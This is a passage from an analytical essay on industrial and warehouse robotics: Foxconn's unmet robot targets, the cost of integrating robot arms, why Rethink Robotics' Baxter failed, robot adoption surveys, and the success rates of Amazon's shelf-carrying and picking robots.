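By September 2012 Foxconn had made about 15,000 robots, 5% of that year's target of 300,000, according to Marbridge Daily's *Foxconn Robot Production Behind Schedule* (2012). Other Chinese reports put the figure at 30,000. In May 2013 the Chinese business magazine Caixin quoted a source close to the company who said it had built some 20,000 "Foxbots", its own brand of robot arm, and that half were still in the warehouse. MacDailyNews' *Whatever happened to Foxconn's one million iPhone-assembling robots?* (2013) reprinted the passage. If the source was right, Foxconn had about 10,000 of its own robots at work, the same number Gou had started with.

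In late 2016 Dai Jia-peng, who ran Foxconn's automation committee, told DIGITIMES that the company had deployed more than 40,000 Foxbots in China. Foxconn had planned to deploy a million robots by 2014, so it had reached about 4% of its target.

Foxconn's own robot counts are inconsistent. In mid-2015, Dai told the *South China Morning Post* that the company had more than 50,000 industrial robots, according to China Labour Bulletin's *What ever happened to Terry Gou’s dream of one million Foxconn robots?* (2015). This higher count may include arms bought from other makers. Gou claimed in June 2014 that Foxconn was adding 30,000 robots a year, but its stock grew by only about 30,000 in the five years after his first announcement.

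Foxconn also had hundreds of thousands of other automated machines, which may explain the claim in *The Second Machine Age*. The IFR would not count most of them as robots.

### Later promises

Gou kept making dated promises about automation, and their units changed from robots to shares of work.

| Made in | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | A fully automated plant | 2017–2022 | Ten unstaffed production lines by late 2016 |
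| February 2015 | Robots and automation do 70% of assembly-line work | 2018 | Gou withdrew it four months later |
| June 2015 | Robots take over 30% of manpower | 2020 | No agreed measure |
| June 2018 | Robots replace 80% of workers | 2023–2028 | Still hiring assembly workers in August 2026 |

iClarified's *Foxconn Faces Major Obstacles to Automating Its Plants* (2012), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes a Hon Hai executive who compared the million-robot target to "a carrot in front of the donkey". Gou said in 2014 that a factory in Chengdu already ran around the clock with the lights off, but he would not say what it made. Dai's later list mentions an unstaffed tablet line in Chengdu, so Gou may have been describing a single line.

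Gou said the media had misquoted him on the 70% figure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Foxconn CEO backpedals on robot takeover*, but *Foxconn expects robots to take over more factory work* attributes the figure to news footage of him speaking. The 30% figure that replaced it cannot be scored because sources disagree on what it measures. TechCentral.ie reported it as a share of manpower, China Labour Bulletin as a level of automation in the Chinese factories, and Quartz (2018) as a share of facilities.

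Foxconn had 837,000 employees in December 2016, about 360,000 fewer than in 2011. If each of the 30,000 robots it had added replaced two to four workers, robots would account for 60,000 to 120,000 of those jobs. Other machinery, changes in orders and seasonal hiring could explain the rest. Fortune (2016) reported that Foxconn had cut 60,000 jobs at one factory, so automation replaced people in some places. But keeping the 80% promise would have reduced the 2016 total to about 170,000 employees, fewer than the 300,000 that the iPhone plant in Zhengzhou alone had been known to employ.

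### Why phone assembly resisted robots

In Foxconn's phone assembly, each worker repeated one small action all day, and an iPad needed 325 steps over five days. Wang considered such structured, predictable tasks well suited to automation, and robots did succeed at some of them. One worker, who plugged components into motherboards, told the *Wall Street Journal* that his line went from 20 or 30 people to five after the robots arrived.

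Foxconn's robots could not do other steps. The first Foxbots could place a part to within 0.05 mm, but Apple's products needed 0.02 mm, according to MacRumors' *Foxconn Robots Proving Unsuitable for iPhone Assembly, Updated Versions in the Works* (2014). Foxconn had adapted them from robots for car factories, where parts are larger and tolerances looser. iPhone in Canada's *Foxconn Robots Unable to Meet Apple Assembly Accuracy Standards* traces the claim to unnamed insiders who spoke to a Chinese news site, so the exact figures are uncertain. Thin cables and adhesive films are also difficult because they bend when a gripper pushes them, and a robot following a fixed path does not feel this and adjust as a person does.

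The pace of new models was another obstacle. Hon Hai's spokesman Louis Woo told the *Journal* that by the time Foxconn had a process running steadily, the product was near its end and the next one was coming. People are much easier to reassign than robots. Foxconn reportedly hired up to 100,000 workers for the iPhone 6, a phone for which Gou had planned about 10,000 Foxbots (Huddleston, 2014, *Apple supplier reportedly using robots to help build iPhone 6*).

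#### Payback on a one-year product

A Foxbot cost up to $25,000, about half the price of other brands. Factory wages in the Pearl River Delta, where Foxconn's Shenzhen plants are, were $315 to $400 a month in 2012. The table uses $25,000 and $400 and ignores upkeep. It puts the cost of an installed system at $75,000, based on IFR's estimate that the arm is about a third of the total.

| What Foxconn pays for | Workers replaced | Yearly saving | Payback |
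|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | 2 | $9,600 | 2.6 years |
| Arm only | 4 | $19,200 | 1.3 years |
| Whole system | 2 | $9,600 | 7.8 years |
| Whole system | 4 | $19,200 | 3.9 years |

Apple releases new iPhones every year. If Foxconn had to scrap a $25,000 arm when the model changed, replacing two workers would have recovered only $9,600 of the price.

This is too harsh, because Foxconn can reprogram an arm for the next phone. But many of the grippers, fixtures, part feeders and programs fit only one model. If half of the other $50,000 went on such things, Foxconn would spend $25,000 a year on refitting to save at most $19,200 in wages, and the system would lose money every year no matter how long the arm lasted. If the robot replaced two workers, refitting would have to cost less than $9,600 a year for it to save anything. Debugging would cut the saving further, by a quarter of the year's total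 if a line took three months to run reliably.

These figures leave out overtime, dormitories and constant recruitment, so they understate what a worker cost Foxconn. But even at double the wage, the saving in the two-worker case would be only $19,200, less than the $25,000 cost of refitting.

Dai gave much the same explanation in He's *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation*, which reports that Foxconn slowed its automation because people were cheaper and adapted better to ever-shorter product lives. Accuracy and cost were each enough to keep robots out of fine assembly, while cost and integration were the obstacles in simpler jobs that robots could do. Foxconn's unstaffed lines fit this explanation, since they made tablets, monitors and all-in-one computers and ran machine tools, work that probably changed less from year to year than phone assembly did.

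### Robots and engineers for the plan

The plan would have missed its deadline even if every robot had worked perfectly. Foxconn needed 290,000 new robots in 2012 and another 700,000 over the following two years. China Daily's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reports that factories worldwide installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than double the number a decade earlier. Worldwide installations in 2014 were therefore below 271,000, and Foxconn alone would have needed about 350,000 that year.

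Foxconn planned to avoid this limit by building its own robots, but in late 2016 it could make only about 10,000 a year. At that rate, the remaining 990,000 would have taken 99 years. The arms alone would have cost $20–25 billion, and complete systems $59–74 billion. Caixin described a $316 million loss in 2012, apparently at Foxconn's Hong Kong-listed subsidiary, as an obstacle to the plan.

Ren C. Luo, who directed a robotics centre at National Taiwan University, thought people would be the main constraint. In NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots*, he estimated that an industrial robot needs at least ten engineers, from design to maintenance, so a million robots would need ten million. This ratio is surely too high for a fleet of similar machines. The same ratio made the 1983 forecast of 1.5 million American robot technicians absurd, and applied to Luo's own count of 1.5 million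 robots worldwide, it would mean that 15 million engineers were already looking after them.

Even at a much lower ratio of one technician for every ten robots, Foxconn would have needed 100,000 technicians. It had chosen 28 technical schools to teach people to use the Foxbot, so each school would have had to train about 3,600 within three years. At one of them, two teachers had only just taken a two-week course themselves.

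### China's growth in factory robots

China reached a million industrial robots in 2021, seven years after the date Gou had set for Foxconn alone to do so. The national stock was about 52,000 when he spoke and 2,027,000 in 2024, almost 39 times as many, after growing roughly 30% a year. Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, a national record at the time and almost exactly the number Foxconn had planned to add in 2012.

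Gou was therefore right about the direction, but IFR's 2012 prediction that China would soon be the largest market was much more accurate than his target. China had an advantage over Foxconn because it had more time and could put robots wherever they were most profitable.

Electronics was still the largest buyer in 2025, taking 96,400 of the 354,000 robots installed in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Car makers took 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700. Robots in car and metal plants mostly weld, load machines or move parts. Much of the electronics work is also handling, so large robot sales to the industry do not mean that robots assemble phones. IFR's robot counts also exclude the machines that mount chips on circuit boards, which is probably the most automated step.

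State policy was ambivalent at first. In 2012 Wang Mengshu, a senior tunnel engineer, told *MIT Technology Review* that China held back labour-saving equipment in some fields to protect employment, and that advanced machines could replace about six million migrant workers in tunnelling. But the government's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, made robotics a priority, and local governments subsidised factories that bought robots.

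China's robot boom began before the national robotics strategy, which IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits for the country's success in modernising its industry. Yearly installations had already risen from about 5,000 in 2009 to 22,577 in 2011. Rising wages and a shortage of willing young workers were pushing factories towards robots, as they had in Japan. The strategy may have done more for Chinese robot makers, whose share of the home market rose from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and was 55% in 2025.

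### What Foxconn has automated by 2026

Foxconn's clearest recent automation success is in AI servers. At Foxconn's technology day on October 30, 2026, Dion Harris of the chip designer Nvidia said Foxconn had fully automated assembly of the compute tray, the unit that holds the processors, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Nvidia had designed the tray to be completely modular. This made assembly easier to automate, an advantage Foxconn did not have with Apple's thin phones.

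Robots also raised the success rate of critical steps in assembling an earlier server rack, the GB300, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). A server rack costs far more than a phone, so a robot that prevents assembly errors can be worth buying even if the wages it saves would never cover its cost. Nvidia supplies software for training Foxconn's robots, so it has a commercial interest in publicising these results.

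Progress is more gradual elsewhere in the company. According to *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide* (Tu, 2026), Foxconn has initial results from AI in injection moulding, machining, circuit-board assembly and production scheduling. Nvidia reports that wheeled humanoids in Foxconn's factories pick and place parts and fasten screws. It also reports that Foxconn estimates a 15% gain in labour productivity from a software agent that helps run its plants.

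Phone assembly still requires many workers. In August 2026 Foxconn was urgently hiring in Zhengzhou, Shenzhen and Nanning for the iPhone 18 Pro, according to Global Times' *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026). The Zhengzhou jobs included assembly and quality inspection, and temporary workers there earned 28 yuan (about $4.20) an hour. At that rate, two people each working 2,000 hours a year cost about $16,700 a year. A $75,000 robot system that replaced them would pay for itself in 4.5 years, and Apple would have changed the phone four times by then.

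## Baxter and robots for small manufacturers

Foxconn's own arms cost about half as much as other brands', but the company still had to refit its systems whenever the product changed. Small factories face the same problem with fewer resources, since they make short runs of many parts and rarely employ robot engineers. Rethink Robotics, a Boston company, tried to build a cheap robot that needed almost no integration work. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, started the company with Ann Whittaker in 2008. It launched the robot, Baxter, in September 2012.

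Baxter had two arms, five cameras and a screen for a face. It cost $22,000 with a warranty and software subscription, but Xconomy's *Rod Brooks and Rethink Reveal an Industrial Robot for the Masses* (2012) noted that the base and hands cost extra. Workers trained it by guiding its arm to a part, pressing a button to close the fingers, and moving the arm to where the part should go. Baxter then repeated the sequence.

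Vanguard Plastics, a small Connecticut manufacturer, had a Baxter on loan. Its president said that showing someone how to program the robot took a couple of minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* (2012). Vanguard's 24 conventional robots worked behind safety fences, and each could take a day to program.

Brooks said that his team could enter an unfamiliar factory and have Baxter doing something useful within an hour. He thought the robot would be worth using even for a two-hour job. He predicted "a revolution", and his company promised a "renaissance" in American manufacturing. Scientific American reported that he hoped to attract the country's 300,000 manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees. He did not forecast sales, and told Xconomy that nobody yet knew how well Baxter would sell. Investors had already put in $62 million when fewer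 than a dozen Baxters existed.

### Springs in the joints

In a conventional robot arm, a motor drives a gearbox and the gearbox turns the joint. All the parts are rigid, so the controller can work out the arm's position from the motor's. Baxter had series elastic actuators, which MIT researchers had invented in the 1990s. These put a spring between the gearbox and the joint, and a sensor measures how far the spring twists. *Safe, Cheap, and Smart* describes how the control system uses the twist to regulate the turning force, or torque, at the joint:

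torque = stiffness of the spring × twist

The springs made Baxter safer because they absorbed some of the shock when an arm hit someone, which gave the robot more time to brake. They also made it cheaper. Rethink could use lighter motors and less precise gearboxes because the springs made up for the gearboxes' irregularities, according to *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

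But the springs also made the arm less accurate. Any load twists the spring, so the joint can move when the motor has not. An error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder moves a hand one metre away by 1.7 mm. Software can correct a steady twist because the sensor measures it, but the arm also tends to wobble after a fast movement, so it has to move slowly or wait to settle. Ilian Bonev, the robotics professor who doubted Foxconn's target, said in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018) that such arms are extremely difficult to control, especially at speed. Bonev had co-founded a company that makes precise robot arms, but former Rethink distributors also blamed the springs.

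Brooks admitted at the launch that Baxter was less precise than other robots. He argued that buyers should care more about adaptability, because Baxter still worked after someone moved it 10 centimetres, while a conventional robot could fail after moving one millimetre. That argument is weaker for a robot that loads a machine tool, where the part has to fit, than for one that puts parts in a box. Rapid-Line, a Michigan metal fabricator, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload its machines. The robots missed their target positions, and the company spent a lot of time troubleshooting.

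Baxter's speed mattered most where people had to wait for it. Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014) describes a customer whose Baxter worked 10% or 20% slower than a person. The customer could accept this because the work area was uncomfortably hot, and Baxter put finished products on a pile instead of handing them to someone. A robot that is 20% slower than a person can do the person's eight hours of work in ten hours.

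Without a pile of parts between stations, the whole line has to run at the robot's pace. Suppose a robot replaces one of ten people on a line and works 15% slower. The other nine also produce 15% less, which wastes the labour of about 1.35 people to save one.

### Sales and closure

Rethink laid off about 20 of its 90 employees in December 2013 as it concentrated on fewer industries. By September 2015 it had sold just over 1,000 robots, a good portion of them to universities. Even if every robot had gone to a different small American manufacturer, Rethink would have reached about 0.3% of the 300,000 that Brooks hoped to attract.

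University laboratories liked Baxter because it was safe, affordable and open to experiment. But their purchases, like research institutions' purchases of humanoids in 2025, did not put robots to work in factories.

In 2015 Rethink released Sawyer, a smaller one-armed robot with the same kind of springs. Sales still fell short of the company's expectations, and it closed on October 3, 2018, after raising about $150 million. A sale to a Chinese company had fallen through because the buyer feared the US government would object on security grounds. A later owner revived the Rethink name in 2024 with another company's robots, then closed the business in 2025 (Demaitre, 2025, *Rethink Robotics shuts down*). That second failure had more to do with unfinished products and lost funding than with Baxter's design.

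### Universal Robots sold more at twice the price

The Danish company Universal Robots also made collaborative arms, which can work near people without a cage. It sold its first in 2008. Its arms had rigid joints, precise gearboxes and sensors that detected a bump so the motors could stop the arm within milliseconds. They were smaller and slower than ordinary industrial robots but could return to the same position about as precisely.

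Universal had sold more than 8,000 arms by the end of 2015, about eight times as many as Rethink. Universal sold its 25,000th arm in September 2018, a few weeks before Rethink closed. Universal's arms started at close to $50,000, compared with about $26,000 for a Sawyer with accessories.

At $25 an hour, a $24,000 difference in price pays for 960 hours of a worker's time, or about 46 minutes per working day over five years. If the cheaper arm needs more extra attention than that, it costs more overall, even before counting lost output.

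Paul Maeder, an investor who sat on Rethink's board, told ASME that customers wanted a robot that was low-cost, simple, fast and repeatable. Rethink had spent a lot of money on making its robots quick to retrain, but Maeder said that factories seldom rearrange their lines and so cared little about this.

Universal also left grippers, cameras and other accessories to outside companies and made them easy to attach. Cox Container, an Alabama company that used a Sawyer to pack plastic bottles, had to ask a local machine shop to make a gripper. Cox's plant manager was happy with the robot's performance, so the springs did not make it unsuitable for every factory job. But of the four Rethink customers ASME interviewed, only Cox was still using its robot.

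Some of the people who criticised Rethink had reasons to prefer its rival. Numatic Engineering, a Californian distributor, sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months with them, then sold 18 Universal arms in its first year with those. Universal was a large part of its business by the time its president spoke to Crowe. Universal also had a four-year head start, and in 2015 Teradyne, a rich test-equipment maker, bought it. But Universal was already outselling Rethink before then, and Maeder, who had reason to defend Rethink, also thought the springs had been a mistake. Technical capability therefore explains Baxter's poor sales much better than price does.

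### The arm's share of the cost

Cheaper arms would have done little for small manufacturers even if the arms had been precise, because most of the money goes on integration. The saving follows from a simple formula:

percentage saved on the system = arm's share of system cost × percentage cut in the arm's price

If the arm is 30% of a system's cost, a $30,000 arm means a $100,000 system. Halving the arm's price lowers the total to $85,000, a saving of 15%.

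Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed managers, engineers and research directors at nine organisations in Germany, France and Italy for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020). One large robot maker, which also sells integration services, told them that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. By that estimate, the robot is only 17–20% of the total cost, compared with about a third in IFR's earlier estimate.

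| Arm's share of system cost | System with a $30,000 arm | Same system with the arm at half price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (IFR) | $90,000 | $75,000 | 17% |
| 30% | $100,000 | $85,000 | 15% |
| 20% (integration costs four times the arm) | $150,000 | $135,000 | 10% |
| 17% (integration costs five times the arm) | $180,000 | $165,000 | 8% |

The problem is worse for a small factory that can keep the robot busy for only half of each shift. If a full-time worker costs $50,000 a year and the system costs $12,000 a year to run, the net saving is $13,000 a year. The $100,000 system then takes 7.7 years to pay for itself, and halving the arm's price shortens this only to 6.5 years. A robot that cost $30,000, including its base and hands, and needed no further integration would pay for itself in 2.3 years.

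Baxter was attractive because Rethink wanted to remove the need for cages, programmers and special layouts as well as cut the price of the arm. The economic case for Baxter was sound if the robot could do the job. When it could not, the buyer had to pay for troubleshooting or custom parts, which brought back some of the integration cost.

The interviews suggest that easy programming and safe arms cut integration costs less than Rethink hoped. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that collaborative robots might be easier to program for simple tasks but were harder for unusual conditions or special requirements. A car maker said that some easy-to-program arms had not sped up integration because they were not robust enough for its production lines.

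Safety depends on the job as well as the arm. An otherwise harmless arm can still injure someone if it is holding a sharp part. For this reason, an electronics manufacturer that used collaborative arms almost exclusively kept them behind Plexiglass on its production lines. It still preferred them because its engineers could stand next to them while testing new set-ups. Another manufacturer called collaborative robotics "slow-motion robotics" because safety rules limit how fast the arms can move near people.

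Companies also complained of a shortage of integrators and of having to call them back for small changes. The car maker often found it cheaper to throw away a line's robots than to reuse them, which makes sense only if the arms are a small part of the cost. One robot maker said that the expense of integration and programming often limits small firms to simple tasks. Sanneman and colleagues did not interview small manufacturers that use robots, so this is a supplier's opinion of its customers.

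### How many firms use robots

Official surveys support the view that robots are still mainly for large companies.

| Survey | Who it covers | All | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016–18 | Companies | 1.8% | 1.2% (1–4 employees) | – |
| United States, 2022 | Companies | 1.3% | 0.8% (1–4 employees) | 21.5% (25,000 or more) |
| United States, 2022 | Manufacturing plants | 6.4% | 1.6% (5 or fewer) | 41% (1,000 or more) |
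| European Union, 2018 | Enterprises with 10 or more employees | 7% | 5% (10–49) | 25% (250 or more) |

The 2016–18 figures are the sums of low, moderate and high use in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*. The newest American figures come from The Body Problem's newsletter article *The Robots Nobody Bought*, which draws on two federal surveys. The European figures come from Daily Sabah (2019).

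The fall from 1.8% to 1.3% may not be real. The later survey let companies answer that robots were "not applicable" to them, and the earlier table has no such category. The European percentages are higher partly because they leave out the smallest firms.

Most companies have no use for a robot, so manufacturers are the fairer group to look at. Among American manufacturers, 8.3% used robots in 2022, while about 30% used specialized equipment and a similar share used specialized software. More than half said robots did not apply to their business. Some of them probably do work that robots cannot do, and others may have decided against robots because of the cost of integration, but the survey does not distinguish between the two groups.

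Among companies that said robots applied to them, about 19% of those with one to four employees used them, compared with about 79% of the largest, though the second figure is imprecise because it is based on few companies. The gap was smaller for software, at 78% and 92%. The wider gap for robots would make sense if each robot needs an expensive installation, since a large company can spread that cost over more production. Large companies also have more of the repetitive work that suits robots, which could also explain the gap.

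The plant figures count a factory as having robots if it operates them, bought any or spent money on them that year. The response rate was 60%, and the Census Bureau labels the data experimental in *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025). Germany has far more robots per worker than most countries, but *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) also found that robot use was relatively rare between 2014 and 2018 and concentrated in a few plants. Larger plants and those short of labour were more likely to go on to adopt robots.

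Robots can still be a good investment for a fairly small company. *A Time to Act* (2025), a report from the American technology policy institute ITIF, cites an industry estimate that robots pay for themselves in 1.2 to 2 years at companies of 150–200 people. Such estimates probably understate the payback period for a typical company, because they describe companies that installed robots, and those tend to have the most suitable tasks.

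### Boston Consulting Group's projection for 2025

In 2015 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group projected that the number of robots in use worldwide would grow by about 10% a year over the next decade, up from 2–3%, as prices fell by more than 20% and more small manufacturers could afford them. It also expected robots' share of factory tasks to rise from about 10% to about 25% by 2025.

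The forecast of robot numbers was good, if a little low. IFR estimated that the world had 1.1 million working robots in 2012 and 5 million in 2025, growth of 11% or 12% a year. Much of this growth was in China. Outside China, the number of working robots grew by at most 9% a year.

The forecast about tasks is much harder to check because no official survey measures the share of factory tasks that robots do. Press reports also differ on what the 25% referred to. Business Standard's *Robotics revolution to redefine manufacturing* describes it as a share of all tasks, while Carrier Management (2015) describes it as a share of the tasks that machines could do, which is a much weaker claim.

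A rough calculation seems to support the projection, but it assumes that the 10% starting share is correct. Growth of 10% a year multiplies the number of robots by 2.6 in ten years. That would raise their share of tasks from 10% to 26% if each robot did the same amount of work and total factory work stayed constant. At the actual growth rate, the share would have reached about 30%.

American data give reason to doubt the 25% figure. Plants with robots employed only a quarter of US manufacturing workers in 2022. If robots did 25% of all factory tasks, and workers everywhere did equal amounts of work, robots would have done about 57% of the tasks in the plants that had them. This is hardly credible when many of those plants have only a few robots. If the 25% referred only to tasks that machines could do, and these were half of all tasks, the robots' share in those plants would be 36%, which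 is still high but not absurd. Data from one country cannot settle a claim about the world average.

Boston Consulting Group's expectation about small manufacturers looks less accurate. American surveys show no rise in the share of small firms using robots between 2018 and 2022, and the Census Bureau (2025) described adoption as relatively steady from 2016 to 2022. Cheaper arms were unlikely to change this quickly, since if the arm is a fifth of a system's cost, a 20% cut in its price lowers the total by only 4%.

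## Amazon's warehouses: moving shelves and picking items

Unlike small manufacturers, Amazon had the money and engineers to fit robots into its work. It bought a robot maker in 2012 and has since designed its own robots, altered its warehouses to suit them and been their main customer. It automated moving shelves within a few years but has barely begun to automate picking items from them. Because the same company took on both jobs, a shortage of money or expertise is unlikely to explain the difference.

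### Robots that carry shelves

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to find what customers have ordered. Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company, built robots that bring the shelves to the workers instead. Amazon bought Kiva for about $775 million, according to BTW Media. Between the purchase and the end of 2012, Kiva lost $62 million on sales of $61 million.

Amazon keeps much of its stock in pods, which *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes as four-sided fabric bookcases divided into bins. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2023) explains that software chooses which unit of an item to use for each order, and therefore which pod has to move. A low wheeled robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage floor. A person there takes out the item, and the robot carries the pod away. Central software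 directs the robots, which find their position by reading coded markers on the floor. Amazon restricts access to the floor, so the robots rarely encounter people.

The robot never has to recognise a product, because every pod has the same underside and the robot lifts it the same way whether it holds books or shampoo. Amazon avoided that harder problem by building a structured environment around the easier task of moving shelves.

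Even this floor needs people, because products fall out of pods, liquids spill, markers get dirty and robots break down. BTW Media describes a 2019 MIT project with Amazon that found employees sometimes had to close off an area much larger than the fault before they could enter safely. This blocked travel lanes and left pickers waiting.

### From 15,000 robots to a million

| Date | Robots at Amazon |
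|---|---|
| 2014 | 15,000 |
| 2018 | about 100,000 |
| 2019 | more than 200,000 |
| 2022 | more than 520,000 |
| June 2025 | 1 million |
| October 2026 | more than 1 million |

The figures up to 2019 come from Fortune (2019), and those for 2022 and 2025 from BTW Media. By these figures, Amazon's robot count grew about 47% a year from 2014 to 2025, the same pace that General Motors' plan for the 1980s required. They slightly overstate Amazon's growth because the early figures count only wheeled drive units, while the later ones include every kind of robot.

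Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said in October 2026 that the company had more than a million robots but only several thousand arms that handle items or packages, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). That would put arms at less than 1% of the fleet.

Amazon says its robots "play a role" in completing 75% of customer orders. That figure includes every order for which a robot carried a pod to a person, so it is not the share of orders that robots fulfil by themselves.

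### Why picking is harder than carrying

A picking robot has to find a specific item, grasp it and remove it without disturbing the items around it. Amazon's warehouses hold millions of different products and new ones arrive constantly, so engineers cannot program the robot for each one. Soft packaging bends, clear plastic is hard for cameras to see, and many items sit behind or underneath others.

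Amazon's success in moving shelves made it harder to automate picking from them. Elastic bands stretch across the front of each bin to stop items falling out while robots carry the pod, and a lip runs along the bottom. A picking robot therefore has to hold the bands aside, lift the item over the lip and pull it out horizontally. Park, Kulick and colleagues, in *Vulcan Pick*, contrast this with lifting an item from an open box, where gravity holds the other items down. When a robot pulls an item off a shelf, friction can drag the next one out with it. People pick from the pods easily, holding the bands aside with one hand and taking the item with the other.

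### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon ran a public contest from 2015 to 2017 to see how well robots from university and company teams could pick items. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports the rules and results of the first round, in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a Kiva pod without human help. The organisers used only the 12 central bins, which an ordinary robot arm could reach, and told the teams in advance which 25 products might appear.

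A robot scored 10 points for picking an item that was alone in its bin, 15 if the bin held one other item and 20 if it held more. Robots earned small bonuses for difficult items. They lost 12 points for removing the wrong item, 5 for damaging one and 3 for dropping the right one.

The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one, for 148 of a possible 190 points. MIT came second with seven items, and the third team picked three. About half of the 26 teams scored nothing. Together, the teams picked 36 correct items out of a possible 312, or 12%.

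The winner picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. Correll and colleagues estimated that a person could pick about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task, with very few errors. The robots also struggled with variations that a person would barely notice. For example, the same rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag and sometimes without one, which greatly affected how well the robots recognised it.

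Although the bins were more cluttered in the 2016 contest, the average picking score of the top ten teams rose by 38%, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Team Delft, the Dutch winner, picked nine of 12 items and took 30 seconds to pick the first.

In 2017 the organisers changed the task to include unfamiliar items. Each robot had 15 minutes to move ten items from a container of 32 into three boxes, and the teams saw half of the 32 items only 45 minutes beforehand. The winning robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt. At that pace it would have made about 86 successful picks an hour, roughly a fifth of a person's rate.

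The three years' results are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. The trials were also short, and the teams had prepared for them and handled a few dozen products instead of millions. A warehouse robot has to work for most of the day without an engineer beside it.

### The arms Amazon put to work

Amazon first deployed arms on an easier task, handling packages that people had already sealed. Its Robin arm uses suction to lift parcels from a pile on a conveyor and put them on mobile robots. Parcels usually have a flat surface to grip, and Robin can take whichever parcel looks easiest to grip. By 2024, Robin arms were working in dozens of warehouses and had made three billion picks.

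*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023) describes a model that Amazon's engineers trained on 394,000 of Robin's picks to predict which grasp would succeed. They compared it with simpler rules in trials of about 1.16 million picks each. The model succeeded 93.73% of the time and the best simple rule 92.28%, so it cut failures by about a fifth. Amazon uses Robin widely despite these failures, which suggests that a failed grasp usually costs the company little.

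Vulcan, which Amazon unveiled in May 2025, handles items in the pods. Its sensors measure how hard it is pushing, so it can nudge items aside without crushing them. One version puts new stock into the bins, and the other picks items for orders.

#### Stowing

In the stowing system, a person checks each item and loads it onto a conveyor that feeds three robot cells. In each cell, a hook pulls the bands aside while an arm uses a thin metal plank to push the stored items together. Small conveyor belts inside the gripper then move the new item into the gap.

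Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 stowing attempts in a working warehouse and found that the robots succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3% the item didn't fit, and the robot kept hold of it for another try. The remaining 4.8% were defects, mostly items that fell on the floor. The robots succeeded 91% of the time when they could insert an item without moving others aside, compared with 67% when they had to make room first.

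The robots stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people on the same floor averaged 243. Amazon designed the system to stow 300 items an hour and handle 80% of items. The robots had made just over 500,000 stows in total, while Amazon's workers make more than 14 billion stows a year.

#### Picking

Park and colleagues tested the picking system on real customer orders in one warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. Software used photographs of the bins to assess which requests were feasible and sent only those to the robot. The robot was assigned 6,561 requests from January to March.

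| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot picked the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Software at the station found no safe way to pick the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Trouble with the bands or the system | 158 | 2.4% |

Park and colleagues emphasise a success rate of 91%, or 4,690 successes in 5,157 attempted picks. That is a fair measure of the arm's skill. The 71.5% figure is a better measure of how much work the robot took off people, though it leaves out requests that the software never sent. The engineers expected the system to accept up to 80% of all requests, in which case it would complete at most about 57% of all requests at these rates.

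The station handled more than 12,000 requests in about six months of six-hour weekdays, or roughly 15 an hour. Amazon may have sent it few requests, so this may not be the robot's top speed, and we cannot tell from the trial whether Vulcan could keep up with a person.

Amazon has not published a newer success rate for Vulcan. In October 2025 it announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms. By February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay in operations but was keeping the underlying technology, according to a note added that month to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*.

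### When 99% success is enough

The number of interventions per hour, calculated as attempts per hour times the failure rate, varies widely among these robots. The table assumes a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure. Vulcan's picking speed is unknown, so two rows apply its failure rates to a robot that picks as fast as a person.

| Robot | Attempts per hour | Failure rate | Failures per hour | Person's time per hour |
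|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 contest winner | 120 | 28% | 34 | 67 minutes |
| Vulcan stowing, defects only | 261 | 4.8% | 13 | 25 minutes |
| Vulcan's picking failures at a person's speed | 400 | 9.1% | 36 | 72 minutes |
| Same, without simple misses | 400 | 3.2% | 13 | 25 minutes |
| 99% success at a person's speed | 400 | 1% | 4 | 8 minutes |

The contest winner's 67 minutes is an overestimate because it could often have tried again by itself. About 65% of Vulcan's failed picks were simple misses that left the item in the bin. The other 35% included items that the robot dropped, damaged or pulled out by mistake. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) distinguishes the same two kinds of failure for other Amazon arms. A robot can easily retry a missed pick, but an item on the floor can get in the way of other robots and may need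 a person to remove it.

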